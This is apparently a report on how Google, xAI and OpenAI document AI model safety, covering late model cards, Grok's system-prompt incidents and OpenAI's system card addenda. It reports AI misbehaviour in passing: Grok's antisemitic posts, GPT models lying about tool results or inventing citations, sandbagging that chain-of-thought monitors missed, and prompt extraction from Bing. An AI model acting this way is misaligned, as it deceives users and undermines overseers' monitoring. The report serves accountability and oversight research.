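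According to the thread's title, Google responded formally after eight days. In June, though, a participant in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* wrote that the company still had not clarified what its model names meant or whether developers could rely on them. Google responded to the complaints about quality by releasing a third preview on 5 June, and its developer lead Logan Kilpatrick said the team had taken the criticism to heart, according to a repost of the news article *Google releases updated Gemini 2.5 Pro*. Google continued to redirect requests. A reply in *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?* confirmed that requests for the May preview had also begun to go to `gemini-2.5-pro`, the final version.

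Google revised the model card three days after the switch, presumably to cover the May model, but its title, "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview", included no version date. A developer who had requested the March model would have had to check the API's response, and know which Google service it came from, to tell which edition of the card applied.

### Whether a preview is a release

Critics relied mainly on two sets of voluntary promises. In one, made at the White House in July 2023, Google and other companies pledged to publish reports on all major public releases of models more powerful than the state of the art at the time. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) says each report should cover "the safety evaluations conducted", significant limitations, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial tests of the model's "fitness for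 deployment". Companies could leave out findings on dangerous capabilities if disclosing those findings would be irresponsible.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Google signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The first requires companies to assess a frontier model's risks "before deploying that model". The eighth requires them to "explain how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" help assess the risks. Signatories also promised "public transparency on the implementation" of the commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society.

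None of these passages defines "release" or "deploying", a gap that lawmakers in California and the EU later had to address. The White House pledge fits Gemini 2.5 Pro well, because a model that anyone can use free of charge is a public release in the ordinary sense, and Google marketed it as exceeding the state of the art. The pledge makes no exception for experimental models. However, the wording that Nolan and Kahn report also sets no deadline, so Google could argue that a report in June still satisfied it.

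Under the first Seoul commitment, companies must assess a model's risks before "deploying" it, but they need not publish the results. If Google assessed the risks before 25 March, it kept this commitment whether or not a preview counts as deployment. PauseAI seems to recognise this. In *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, its background paper to the parliamentarians' letter, it accuses Google of violating only the "spirit" of the first commitment, but of explicitly violating the eighth.

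The accusation that Google broke the eighth commitment is stronger because it doesn't depend on how Google labeled the release. In April, Fortune asked Google whether the UK's AI Security Institute or its American counterpart had evaluated the model, and Google did not answer. Google had released the final version by the end of June, and according to PauseAI, none of the reports named the external testers or stated whether governments had been involved.

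Google rejected the accusations as "inaccurate". It told Fortune that Gemini 2.5 Pro had gone through "pre-release testing", including evaluations during development and "assurance evaluations" before launch, so by its account only the publication was late. It also argued that experimental releases exist to gather feedback for improving a model before the final launch, and that documentation would follow at general availability. In the preview's card, Google promised a detailed technical report "once per model family's release", after the whole 2.5 series had become generally available.

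This order of work has some merit. Google offered three dated versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the 72 days from 25 March to 5 June, so a full technical report on the first would have been out of date after six weeks. Google seems to have followed the same practice before. *Model cards*, Google DeepMind's public list of the cards and their dates, has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro and includes a footnote that the model was "released as an experimental model only".

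Google's argument is weaker as a reason to publish nothing. People who used the model in March were exposed to whatever risks the March version had, and a report on the June version could not help them. Gathering feedback from a limited group would be a good reason to delay documentation, but by mid-April Google was making the model widely available to American college students. OpenAI had written a system card even for the limited preview of DALL·E 2. Google itself published a card for the preview after 22 days, so the preview label evidently did not prevent it from writing one.

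Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, offered two possible explanations for the delay. Google might not have finished its safety testing before it released the model, and might still not have finished by mid-April. Or it might have finished testing but adopted a new policy of withholding the results until the model was available to all Google users. He called the six-page card "meager" and saw signs of a race to the bottom.

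Google's statements favour the second explanation. It said it had tested the model before launch, and it wrote in the card that the detailed report would come after general availability. The first explanation may still be partly true. In August Google told Fortune that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5. It told TIME that the companies Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis were also among the testers, and that the institute had received the model only after its release on 25 March. The institute's evaluation therefore could not have affected the decision to launch.

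Under the first explanation, the public was using an insufficiently tested model, while under the second, Google had the evidence but did not publish it for a few weeks. In March and April nobody outside the company could tell which was true. Even a short preliminary card listing the completed tests would have answered much of the question.

Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, said that nobody would bring a car or a plane to market and look into its safety afterwards. Her comparison fits only if Google postponed important tests. If it only delayed the report, a closer comparison would be a carmaker that has run its crash tests but won't yet publish the ratings.

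Like Google, OpenAI used a label to justify missing documentation. It published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying the model was "not a frontier model", although it advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, for which it had published a report. If developers choose the labels for their own models, they can decide whether their promises to publish documentation apply.

*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the 60 parliamentarians asked Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible. They also asked it to publish safety reports on a set timeline for every future release, name the agencies and other third parties that had tested each model, and give the test dates. Google replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was fulfilling its commitments.

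Public access is a practical criterion because outsiders can observe it and the developer can't change it by renaming the product. But it would require some documentation for every public experiment, however small. The developer might then run fewer experiments or restrict early access to selected partners, which the criterion wouldn't cover.

### From Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon

The table compares Gemini 2.5 Pro with its main successors, whose launches look different. Google DeepMind's list is the source for model card dates from November 2025 onwards. The last column covers reports under the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's procedure for assessing severe risks from its most capable models.

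| Model | First public access | Label at launch | Model card | Days from access to card | Frontier safety report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Experimental | 16 April 2025 | 22 | None listed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Preview | 18 November 2025 | 0 | November 2025, online by the 19th |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | Preview | 19 February 2026 | 0 | None listed by late July 2026 |
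| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | Generally available | 19 May 2026 | 0 | None listed by late July 2026 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 21 July 2026 | No preview label | 21 July 2026 | 0 | None listed by late July 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | Public launch after restricted access from 30 September | 13 October 2026 | 0 | October 2026 |

Google DeepMind's list gives the date each model card was last updated, which may be later than the date it was first published. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the list gives 27 June 2025. This does not weaken the result for the newer models, because a card last updated on launch day must have been published by that day.

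So Google now publishes a model card as soon as the public can use a model, even if the model is still labeled a preview. This matters more than it would have in early 2025, because a model may now never leave preview. Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro, its flagship model of November 2025, after 111 days, while it was still labeled a preview. If Google had continued to wait for general availability before publishing documentation, Gemini 3 Pro might never have received any.

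Google also began to steer regular customers towards previews. A third-party copy of its retirement notices, Nekro Agent's *Model Deprecations & Discontinuations & Redirections* (2026), lists `gemini-3.1-pro-preview` as the recommended replacement for `gemini-2.5-pro`. Customers who followed that advice moved from a generally available model to one that Google might be able to change without notice under its preview terms. It would be hard to argue that a model Google recommended as a replacement had not been released.

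Google has published the longer reports much less regularly than the model cards. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, machine learning research and harmful manipulation, along with an exploratory approach to misalignment. Google published it within about a day of the model's launch. Three months later, the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) described Gemini 3.1 Pro as Google's most advanced model for complex tasks. Yet in late July 2026, Google DeepMind's frontier safety page still listed only the Gemini 3 Pro report. The page directs readers to such reports for full results and to model cards for summaries, so users of the stronger model apparently had only the summary.

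Model cards for minor versions depend heavily on earlier cards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card, published 23 days earlier, for more on known limitations and acceptable use. Google built 3.6 Flash on Gemini 3.5 Flash. The 3.7 card says Google had "recently strengthened the mitigations across Frontier Safety", but the passage doesn't specify which mitigations or by how much. Referring to earlier cards makes it easier to publish a new one on launch day, but readers have to trust that the new model shares the old one's limitations.

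Bankston also worried in 2025 that if Google reported "once per model family", it might stop publishing separate results for versions tuned for special purposes such as cybersecurity, although tuning can change a model's behaviour considerably. In July 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a version built to find and repair software vulnerabilities, for governments and trusted partners only. Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber followed in September. Neither has its own entry in the list of model cards. Google may have documented them privately for their users, and restricted access reduces the risk to the public. But the models are dual-use, as Google acknowledges, and they are close to the case Bankston worried about.

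Gemini 4 Argon also started with a restricted group. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced it on 30 September as "rolling out soon". The first users were members of Google's Fairwind Program, which gives trusted cybersecurity partners, governments and some cloud customers early access to powerful models. According to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model*, the company said it would gather their feedback while it adjusted the guardrails, and that it was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for pre-release access. The 2025 argument about gathering feedback is convincing here because the group is small.

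Thirteen days passed between that announcement and the date on Argon's model card. The list shows only the latest update, so an earlier version of the card may have existed. Under the parliamentarians' definition, the delay wouldn't count because the public had no access. But the partners were using the model for real security work, and they needed to know how it might fail at least as much as later users did.

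*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published on 13 October, the day of the model's public launch, describes Google's approach to its safety. The accompanying *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate passages on independent external testing for weapons-related risks, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. This is a large change from the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card, which did not mention external testing. It is also an improvement on November 2025, when the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Google had disclosed little about external testing of Gemini 3 Pro and had not named the testers.

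In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi wrote that the report on Argon is 217 pages long and its model card 14. He liked having a short card and a long report, but the report frustrated him because he often couldn't tell what a score meant. He also noticed that Google compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and with Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always came out ahead. The clearest example, he wrote, was sycophancy. To tell whether a new model flatters users more than the last one, readers need the same comparison in every card, but Google can choose a different one each time, even when it publishes the card on launch day.

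## xAI's Grok prompt changes and the publication of system prompts

A developer can make a launch-day model card out of date within minutes by rewriting the system prompt. Prompt changes to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had serious effects in May and July 2025. After the May change, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. After the July change, it posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". By xAI's account, neither episode involved a new model.

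### The unauthorised change of May 2025

Grok replies to users in public threads through an account on X, Musk's social network. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the bot's system prompt. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, xAI called the edit "an unauthorized modification" that violated company policy by directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI did not name the person responsible.

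xAI reversed the edit, but it is unclear how long it was live. The company explained it publicly on Thursday night, about a day and a half after it began. The extent of its effects is also uncertain. Grok had questioned the historical consensus on the number of people killed in the Holocaust, and xAI did not clarify whether the same edit was to blame, according to The Decoder (2025). The company had already attributed an incident in February to an unauthorised prompt change. In a post he later deleted, Igor Babuschkin of xAI blamed one such change on an employee who had made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", as Willison recorded.

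Neowin reported that the May edit had bypassed xAI's existing review of prompt changes and that the company announced additional checks. xAI also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for storing code and tracking its revisions. The public could now "give feedback to every prompt change that we make to Grok", according to the company's statement in IT-Online. The news report *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* found that, of the major AI companies it checked, only xAI and Anthropic made their system prompts public at the time.

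GitHub records each revision as a "commit", which shows the added and deleted lines and the time of the change. Outsiders can therefore compare two versions of Grok's prompt without relying on xAI's description of the difference. These records are far more exact than OpenAI's April 2025 note that it had made "subtle changes" to how GPT-4o responds.

The repository has limits, though. xAI describes its contents as prompts for the Grok chat assistant and the bot on X. These are mostly templates with blanks that a program fills in before the text goes to the model. The published file can therefore differ from what the model receives, and outsiders have to trust that xAI's servers use that file.

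### What outsiders could see in July

On Friday 4 July 2025, Musk announced that Grok had improved "significantly". At 7:01 p.m. Eastern time that Sunday, xAI added lines to the public prompts instructing Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that were well substantiated. The report *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* described the new lines and warned that xAI might also have made changes it had not published.

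Outsiders used the prompt history much as xAI had promised. Lucas Hansen, a programmer and co-founder of CivAI, a nonprofit that informs the public about AI, compared the new prompt with an earlier version for Fortune (2025). An update two months earlier had told Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media, and the new instructions went further.

When the antisemitic posts appeared, the published lines seemed the obvious cause. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that the posts came directly after that weekend's public prompt change. On 10 July, Willison's "best guess" was that the same lines had caused the problem.

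xAI gave a different explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July, it had updated a piece of code that supplied instructions to the bot on X, and the update brought back a set of old instructions that were no longer meant to be in use. The update was live for 16 hours, until xAI temporarily disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. By its own account, xAI noticed the undesired responses on the morning of 8 July, so the bot probably stayed online for at least three more hours. The company then removed the old code, restructured the system and said it would publish the new prompt.

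To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions and observing how the answers changed. It blamed three passages. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, these lines made Grok put engagement ahead of its stated values and repeat views already expressed in a thread, including hate speech.

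Willison found that the first of these passages did not appear in the history of the published prompts. The history therefore included a change from about 31 hours before the faulty update, but apparently not the change that caused the harm. Anyone monitoring the repository would have had a reason to test Grok on Sunday evening, but could not have seen the instructions that went live on Monday night.

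An incomplete log can be worse than no log for diagnosis, because people focus on what it contains. Willison corrected his post on 12 July after xAI's explanation. He also urged xAI to update the repository automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt, because the manual process was inadequate. Automatic updates would help, but they would not have revealed the old instructions, which came in through other code. To catch those, xAI would have had to publish the complete text that reached the model, or at least compare it with the public file and flag any differences.

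xAI's explanation also leaves some doubt about the cause. Nobody outside the company could check it, and xAI itself removed the permission for politically incorrect claims from Grok 3's prompt after the posts, as The Decoder reported. Grok 4's prompt still contained a similar permission. Ian Bicking, whom Willison quoted, objected that a small prompt change does not push other companies' models into racism. Willison added that even if the prompt had unlocked the behaviour, this showed that xAI was much less careful about model safety than other developers. Musk also put some of the blame on the underlying model. He wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative.

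### When Grok's model cards appeared

xAI launched Grok 4 in a livestream late on Wednesday 9 July 2025, the day after it had disabled the bot. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) covers the benchmark results that the company presented there. The model came without a card, and eight days later it still had none, as reported by Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*.

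xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gives 20 August as the date of its last update, 42 days after the launch. An earlier edition may have existed. The card does not mention the incidents of May or July, but it shows why prompt changes matter so much for Grok. xAI put its refusal policy and its instructions to be honest in the system prompt, and called such instructions its "primary safeguard" against deception and similar tendencies. A commit that deleted those lines would have removed a safety measure.

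The table compares the dates on later cards with the earliest public use that xAI or press reports establish.

| Model | Earliest public use established | Date on the card | Revision date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 (last update) | None given |
| Grok 4 Fast | By 20 September 2025 | 19 September 2025 (last update) | None given |
| Grok 4.1 | 1 November 2025, preliminary builds | 17 November 2025 | None given |
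| Grok 4.20 | By 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026 | None given |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 |
| Grok 4.6 | By 17 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | 17 August 2026 |

xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) has a date within a day of the first outside tests, so xAI clearly could produce a card quickly. With Grok 4.1, however, it started serving the model before it announced it. From 1 to 14 November 2025 the company sent preliminary builds to a growing share of its users in what xAI itself called a "silent rollout". For up to 16 days, some people were using versions of Grok 4.1 that no card described. xAI disclosed the dates afterwards, but that did not help anyone who wondered at the time why Grok had changed.

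xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) also corrects an error in earlier cards. xAI measures refusals with several thousand harmful requests in six languages, but in previous cards it had mistakenly reported results for the English requests only. The Grok 4 card had shown that the model answered practically none of them. With all six languages included, Grok 4.1 answered 7% when it reasoned first and 5% when it did not. xAI warned that the two sets of results aren't comparable, so readers can't tell whether the new model was any worse than Grok 4. Anyone with a saved copy of the August card would still have the English-only figures and no sign that they were wrong.

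Some baselines changed without such a warning. The Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 cards give Grok 4 a score of 0.60 on a virology troubleshooting test. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives it 0.55 and does not explain the difference. The earlier cards used only the test's text questions, which may be why the scores differ.

In 2026 the company, which by then also operated as SpaceXAI, began dating its revisions. It launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July, the same day Axios published *Scoop* (2026). SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July, with a revision date of 20 July.

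SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) goes further and includes a changelog on its second page. The entry for 17 August, five days after the card's original date, lists new results, a harder version of one test, and corrected results on four others, including tests of self-harm responses, dishonesty and compliance with harmful hacking requests. This is better than changing the card without a record, but the changelog gives neither the old figures nor the cause of the errors. In the revised card, Grok 4.6 does worse than Grok 4.5 on dishonesty (1.90% against 0.67%) and self-harm (0.84% against 0.50%). A reader without the original card can't tell whether it showed the same decline.

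The company also wrote in the Grok 4.6 card that it would "never silently downgrade intelligence or fall back to other models". That promise covers one kind of silent update, but not new prompts or filters. At the time of the revision, SpaceXAI had not yet added Grok 4.6 to its own apps or to X. Once it does, the model will reply in the public threads where both 2025 incidents took place, probably under different instructions from those its coding customers use.

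### Published prompts as a changelog

Publishing a prompt takes almost no effort and shows its exact wording, but the text is a poor guide to what the model will do. Shortly after Grok 4's launch, users noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. Its system prompt contained no instruction to do this. According to xAI, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, identified itself as xAI's model, and looked up what the company or Musk had said.

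The public history was most useful during the repair, when outsiders could follow each attempt. On 15 July Willison linked to the commit in which xAI told Grok that its answers should come from independent analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". A separate commit dealt with questions about Grok's surname. The model had none, so it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI told it to avoid such searches and later added "even when asked", presumably because the first wording had not been enough. Outsiders still had to question Grok themselves to find out whether the changes worked.

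The same edit can also affect models very differently. xAI ran automated audits of Grok 4.20 that simulated pressure to cooperate with misuse. When the model acted as an agent, using tools to carry out tasks, it cooperated in 18% of cases, and in 32% when xAI replaced the system prompt with one that encouraged misuse. With the same change, Grok 4.1's rate had gone from 24% to 20%, and Grok 4's had stayed at 16%. xAI attributed the new weakness to Grok 4.20's improved ability to follow system prompts. As models get better at this, prompt changes probably need more testing, because a careless or malicious line will have more effect.

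A useful entry in a prompt changelog would pair the changed lines with test results from before and after. Most of this work takes little effort, since xAI grades its refusal tests with another model, and in July it traced Grok's bad behaviour to individual lines within four days. The Grok 4 card says that the system prompt "sharply reduces" deception and political bias, but it gives scores only with the prompt in place, so nobody outside xAI can estimate how much protection would be lost if the company deleted a line.

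The tests would also have to cover the relevant behaviour. In the Grok 4 card, xAI measured political bias by asking paired questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and the reverse, and comparing the tone of the answers. This was the test in that card closest to the subject of the 2025 prompt changes, but the cards for Grok 4.1, 4.20 and 4.6 contain no result for it. Refusal tests are a weak substitute because they mostly check whether a model helps with crimes, whereas Grok's posts in July were abuse in a public thread.

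Published prompts also leave out much of the product. Anthropic's notes cover the system prompts of its Claude apps but omit tool instructions and the classifiers that screen requests. They don't apply to the API, where customers write their own prompts. xAI's filters, which block requests on topics such as biological and chemical weapons, are also separate from its prompts. xAI can retrain or loosen a filter without changing the published text, which is one reason for proposals to log changes to every component.

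Even for prompts, it can be unclear what the published documentation covers. In July 2025 a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, available only on a $300-a-month plan, would not reveal its system prompt. Willison first thought this was a deliberate restriction, then noted that it might be a display error or the result of a web search, and concluded that outsiders could not tell which explanation was right.

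Developers have some good reasons to withhold instructions. xAI found that warning Grok 4 about jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, greatly reduced their success. An attacker who knew the exact warning could try to write prompts that get around it. Prompts may also reveal unannounced features or work that competitors could copy. But secrecy often fails. Microsoft instructed its Bing chatbot to conceal its internal name, "Sydney", and users extracted the instructions anyway. A developer that wants to keep a passage private could still publish the date it changed, its purpose and the test results without revealing the wording.

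## OpenAI's system card addenda from GPT-5 to GPT-6

xAI's published prompts show exactly what the company changed, but not how the change affected Grok's behaviour. OpenAI's system card addenda do roughly the reverse. In an addendum OpenAI reports new test results for an updated model, gives little detail on how it trained the update, and refers readers to an earlier card for the safeguards and often for part of the risk assessment. It wrote addenda for the GPT-5 models of late 2025 and was still writing them for GPT-6 a year later. The format makes it possible to publish test results on launch day even when launches are only a few weeks apart. After several updates, though, readers can struggle to tell which claims OpenAI has tested recently and which it has carried over from an older model.

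### What an addendum contains

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) is only four pages long. It covers two models from November 2025, a conversational one (Instant) and one that reasons longer before answering (Thinking).

OpenAI reran its basic safety tests on both models. The largest test uses difficult conversations in 13 categories, such as harassment, extremism and self-harm. OpenAI builds these conversations around cases that its existing models handled badly and measures the share of answers that comply with its policies. A score of 0.90 therefore doesn't mean that one in ten ordinary users gets a harmful answer. OpenAI also tested the models with known jailbreaks and harmful combinations of text and images.

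OpenAI wrote that the safeguards were "largely the same" as in the GPT-5 system card of August 2025 and did not describe them again, so readers have to look them up in that card. The word "largely" implies some exceptions, but OpenAI listed none.

The last part covers the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's procedure for tracking capabilities that could cause severe harm. The framework has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI continued to treat GPT-5.1 as High in biology and chemistry and gave no new results. For cybersecurity and self-improvement, OpenAI tested "near-final checkpoints" and concluded that the models had no plausible chance of reaching High. It gave no scores for these tests and did not say how the checkpoints differed from the released models.

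The addendum's one-sentence rating is ambiguous. The addendum covers two models, and OpenAI applied the High rating to "GPT-5.1", so readers would probably assume that it meant both. When OpenAI mentioned the rating again a month later, it named only GPT-5.1 Thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) calls that model the first Instant model to be treated as High in cybersecurity and biology. GPT-5.1 Instant therefore probably never had the rating that the addendum seemed to give it.

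### From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, 29 days after the addendum, and documented it in *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The table traces the GPT-5 card's main safety claims through the addendum and the update. "Dropped" means a document has no result on a subject the GPT-5 card covered, although OpenAI may still have run the test.

| Safety claim | GPT-5.1 addendum | GPT-5.2 update |
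|---|---|---|
| Declines to produce disallowed content | Retested | Retested |
| Responds safely to signs of psychosis or emotional dependence | Retested, with tests introduced in October 2025 | Retested |
| Resists jailbreaks | Retested | Retested on a harder selection of prompts |
| Handles harmful image requests safely | Retested | Retested |
| Avoids sycophancy | Dropped | Dropped |
| Avoids deceiving users | Dropped | Retested |
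| Gives accurate answers, including on health | Dropped | Retested |
| Resists prompt injection | Dropped | Retested against known attacks |
| High rating in biology and chemistry | Inherited | Retested and kept (Thinking only) |
| Below High in cybersecurity and self-improvement | Retested on near-final checkpoints | Retested on final checkpoints |
| Safeguards for the High rating | Inherited | Inherited |
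| Other safeguards | Inherited as "largely the same" | Inherited as "largely the same", with additions |

For GPT-5.2, OpenAI used automated monitors to check the model's reasoning for deception in a large sample of conversations from an A/B test. GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive 1.6% of the time, for example by lying about what a tool had returned or making up a citation. OpenAI described this rate as significantly lower than GPT-5.1's and slightly lower than GPT-5's, so GPT-5.1 had apparently deceived users more often than GPT-5. The GPT-5.1 addendum did not include a deception test, so its readers could not have known this until OpenAI published the GPT-5.2 results.

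Neither document covers sycophancy. After the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI had promised to include sycophancy tests in its deployment process, and it described its tests in the GPT-5 card. It may have run them on both models without reporting the results. A published result would have been especially useful for GPT-5.1 Instant, because OpenAI had made it "more conversational". The closest published test measures emotional reliance, on which GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.945, compared with 0.986 for the October version of GPT-5 Instant.

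When OpenAI did retest, readers could check its summary against the scores. It called GPT-5.1 Thinking's performance on disallowed content "comparable" to GPT-5 Thinking's. The new model scored lower in ten of the 13 categories, higher in two and the same in one. Most of the differences are small, and without margins of error, some could be noise. But scores fell from 0.815 to 0.747 for harassment and from 0.953 to 0.901 for sexual content involving minors. OpenAI acknowledged "light regressions" on harassment, hateful language and disallowed sexual content and said it was working on them. The 2026 release notes discussed earlier don't give readers enough information to dispute such a judgement.

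OpenAI compared GPT-5.1 Instant with two older versions, which it labeled by date. On conversations about mental health, the version of 15 August scored 0.251, the version of 3 October 0.944, and GPT-5.1 Instant 0.883. A comparison with the August version alone would have shown a large improvement and hidden the small decline since October. By reporting both, OpenAI avoided the selective choice of baselines that thezvi criticised in Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon. The dated labels are also an improvement on the GPT-5 card, which did not name a snapshot.

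OpenAI made the October version with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. It deployed that version on 3 October and published the test results on 27 October, in *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). For those 24 days, people in distress were talking to a model whose test results nobody outside the company could read. The update had improved the model, so the delay probably did little harm in this case.

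The GPT-5.2 update is much more detailed than the GPT-5.1 addendum. OpenAI reran its biological tests and found no definitive evidence that the models could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it considered them close to that ability and kept the High rating. Carrying over a High rating is cautious, because if the rating is wrong, the models only get more safeguards than they need. Carrying over a low rating is riskier, and in both documents OpenAI based its low ratings on new tests.

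If OpenAI had carried GPT-5.2's cybersecurity rating forward to later models without those tests, the rating would have been wrong within three months. On 11 December 2025, OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.2 had no plausible chance of reaching High. A week later, *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) introduced GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding version with "significantly stronger cybersecurity capabilities". On 5 March 2026, OpenAI treated the general-purpose GPT-5.4 Thinking as High.

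"Largely the same" also understated the changes in December. GPT-5.2 Instant refused fewer requests for sexual text than its predecessor. OpenAI added safeguards in ChatGPT to limit this behaviour and was in the early stages of introducing a system that estimates whether a user is under 18. It disclosed all of this under the test results for disallowed content, so someone who read only the introduction would have concluded that little had changed. OpenAI also described the new safeguards as part of ChatGPT, so developers who called the model through the API could not assume they had the same protection.

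*GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), published on 3 March, again described the safeguards as largely the same as those of the previous model, GPT-5.2 Instant. A reader who wanted the full description had to go from that card to the GPT-5.2 update, and from there to the GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 documents. Two days later, the GPT-5.4 card still referred readers to the GPT-5 card, by then almost seven months old, for the biological safeguards.

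### Testing on recent conversations

Fixed test conversations show how a model handles difficult cases, but not how often users will encounter problems. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a pilot meant to estimate that frequency before release. OpenAI took recent conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking, removed identifying details, and had GPT-5.4 Thinking write a new final answer to each. It then used automatic labelling to estimate how often the new answers broke its policies or were deceptive. For example, it estimated that 99.9534% of answers would comply with its harassment policy, which means about 466 violations per million answers before OpenAI's other safeguards block any.

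This method suits frequent releases because OpenAI already has the conversations and can repeat the test for each new model without recruiting anyone. It also covers ordinary use. Such a test could plausibly have revealed GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 if someone had thought to label answers for flattery.

In the pilot, GPT-5.4 wrote only the last answer, so the test can't show how it would have steered a conversation from the start. A model that slowly draws a user into a delusion could pass. OpenAI covers this risk with a separate test, introduced before GPT-5.3 Instant, in which a simulated user reacts to what the model writes. The old traffic also reflects what people asked an older model to do, and a model with new abilities will attract new requests. OpenAI claims only that the method can predict very large increases in bad behaviour, and it uses the estimates mainly to check for serious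 regressions.

By September 2026 OpenAI had apparently extended the approach to coding agents. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasting misaligned behaviour by simulating deployment with the company's internal Codex traffic.

OpenAI has also tried to report results between launches. In May 2025 it opened the Safety Evaluations Hub, a website intended to share safety metrics on an ongoing basis. Automated tests suit such a site because a developer can rerun them after any update. OpenAI's newer site, *Deployment safety*, is a list of documents, each tied to a particular launch or update. In a copy of the list from autumn 2026, four of the eight recent documents were addenda or updates. A shared table of metrics makes models easier to compare, but only while the tests stay the same, and OpenAI changes its tests often. A list of documents keeps each result next to the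 description of its test, but readers have to compare models themselves.

### New models under old names

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI put new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna into ChatGPT, while Codex and ChatGPT Work continued to use the July versions under the same names. An outsider could easily have missed the change. OpenAI documented it in an update, *GPT-5.6* (2026), which distinguishes the versions by month. *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the July models in full.

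OpenAI retested the August models on both safety and dangerous capabilities, gave them the same ratings as the July models, and applied the same safeguards. It explained that it ran the safety tests at the lowest reasoning effort, which most users get, and the capability tests at the highest, to find the upper limit of what the models could do. The ChatGPT release notes for the same day contained much less information and did not mention that GPT-5.6 Sol had become worse on one of the most sensitive tests.

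In simulated conversations about self-harm, Sol did significantly worse than the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced. OpenAI launched Sol despite this result. Undesirable responses had not increased in online experiments, and the company said it would keep monitoring and investigate why the simulated and online results differed.

That reassurance is fairly weak, because OpenAI had warned in the GPT-5.1 addendum that bad responses to people in distress are so rare, and A/B tests so small, that such measurements have wide error bars. An online experiment could therefore easily miss a real increase. But OpenAI designs the simulated conversations to be much harder than normal use, so a worse score there need not mean more harm. In May 2025, OpenAI had promised that good A/B results would not override serious concerns about a model's behaviour. Whether it kept that promise in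 August depends on how bad the self-harm result was, and OpenAI doesn't publish the score at which it would stop a launch.

### Edits to published cards

OpenAI also adds to cards long after publication. On 24 April 2026 it added a section to the GPT-5.2 update on chain-of-thought monitorability, which is how well a monitor can detect bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before its answer. GPT-5.2 Thinking did somewhat worse than GPT-5 Thinking. Flaws in the tests probably caused some of the decline, but in the tests for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately gives a wrong answer, OpenAI found apparently genuine cases that the monitor had missed. It published the section 134 days after GPT-5.2's release, when GPT-5.4 Thinking had been available for seven weeks.

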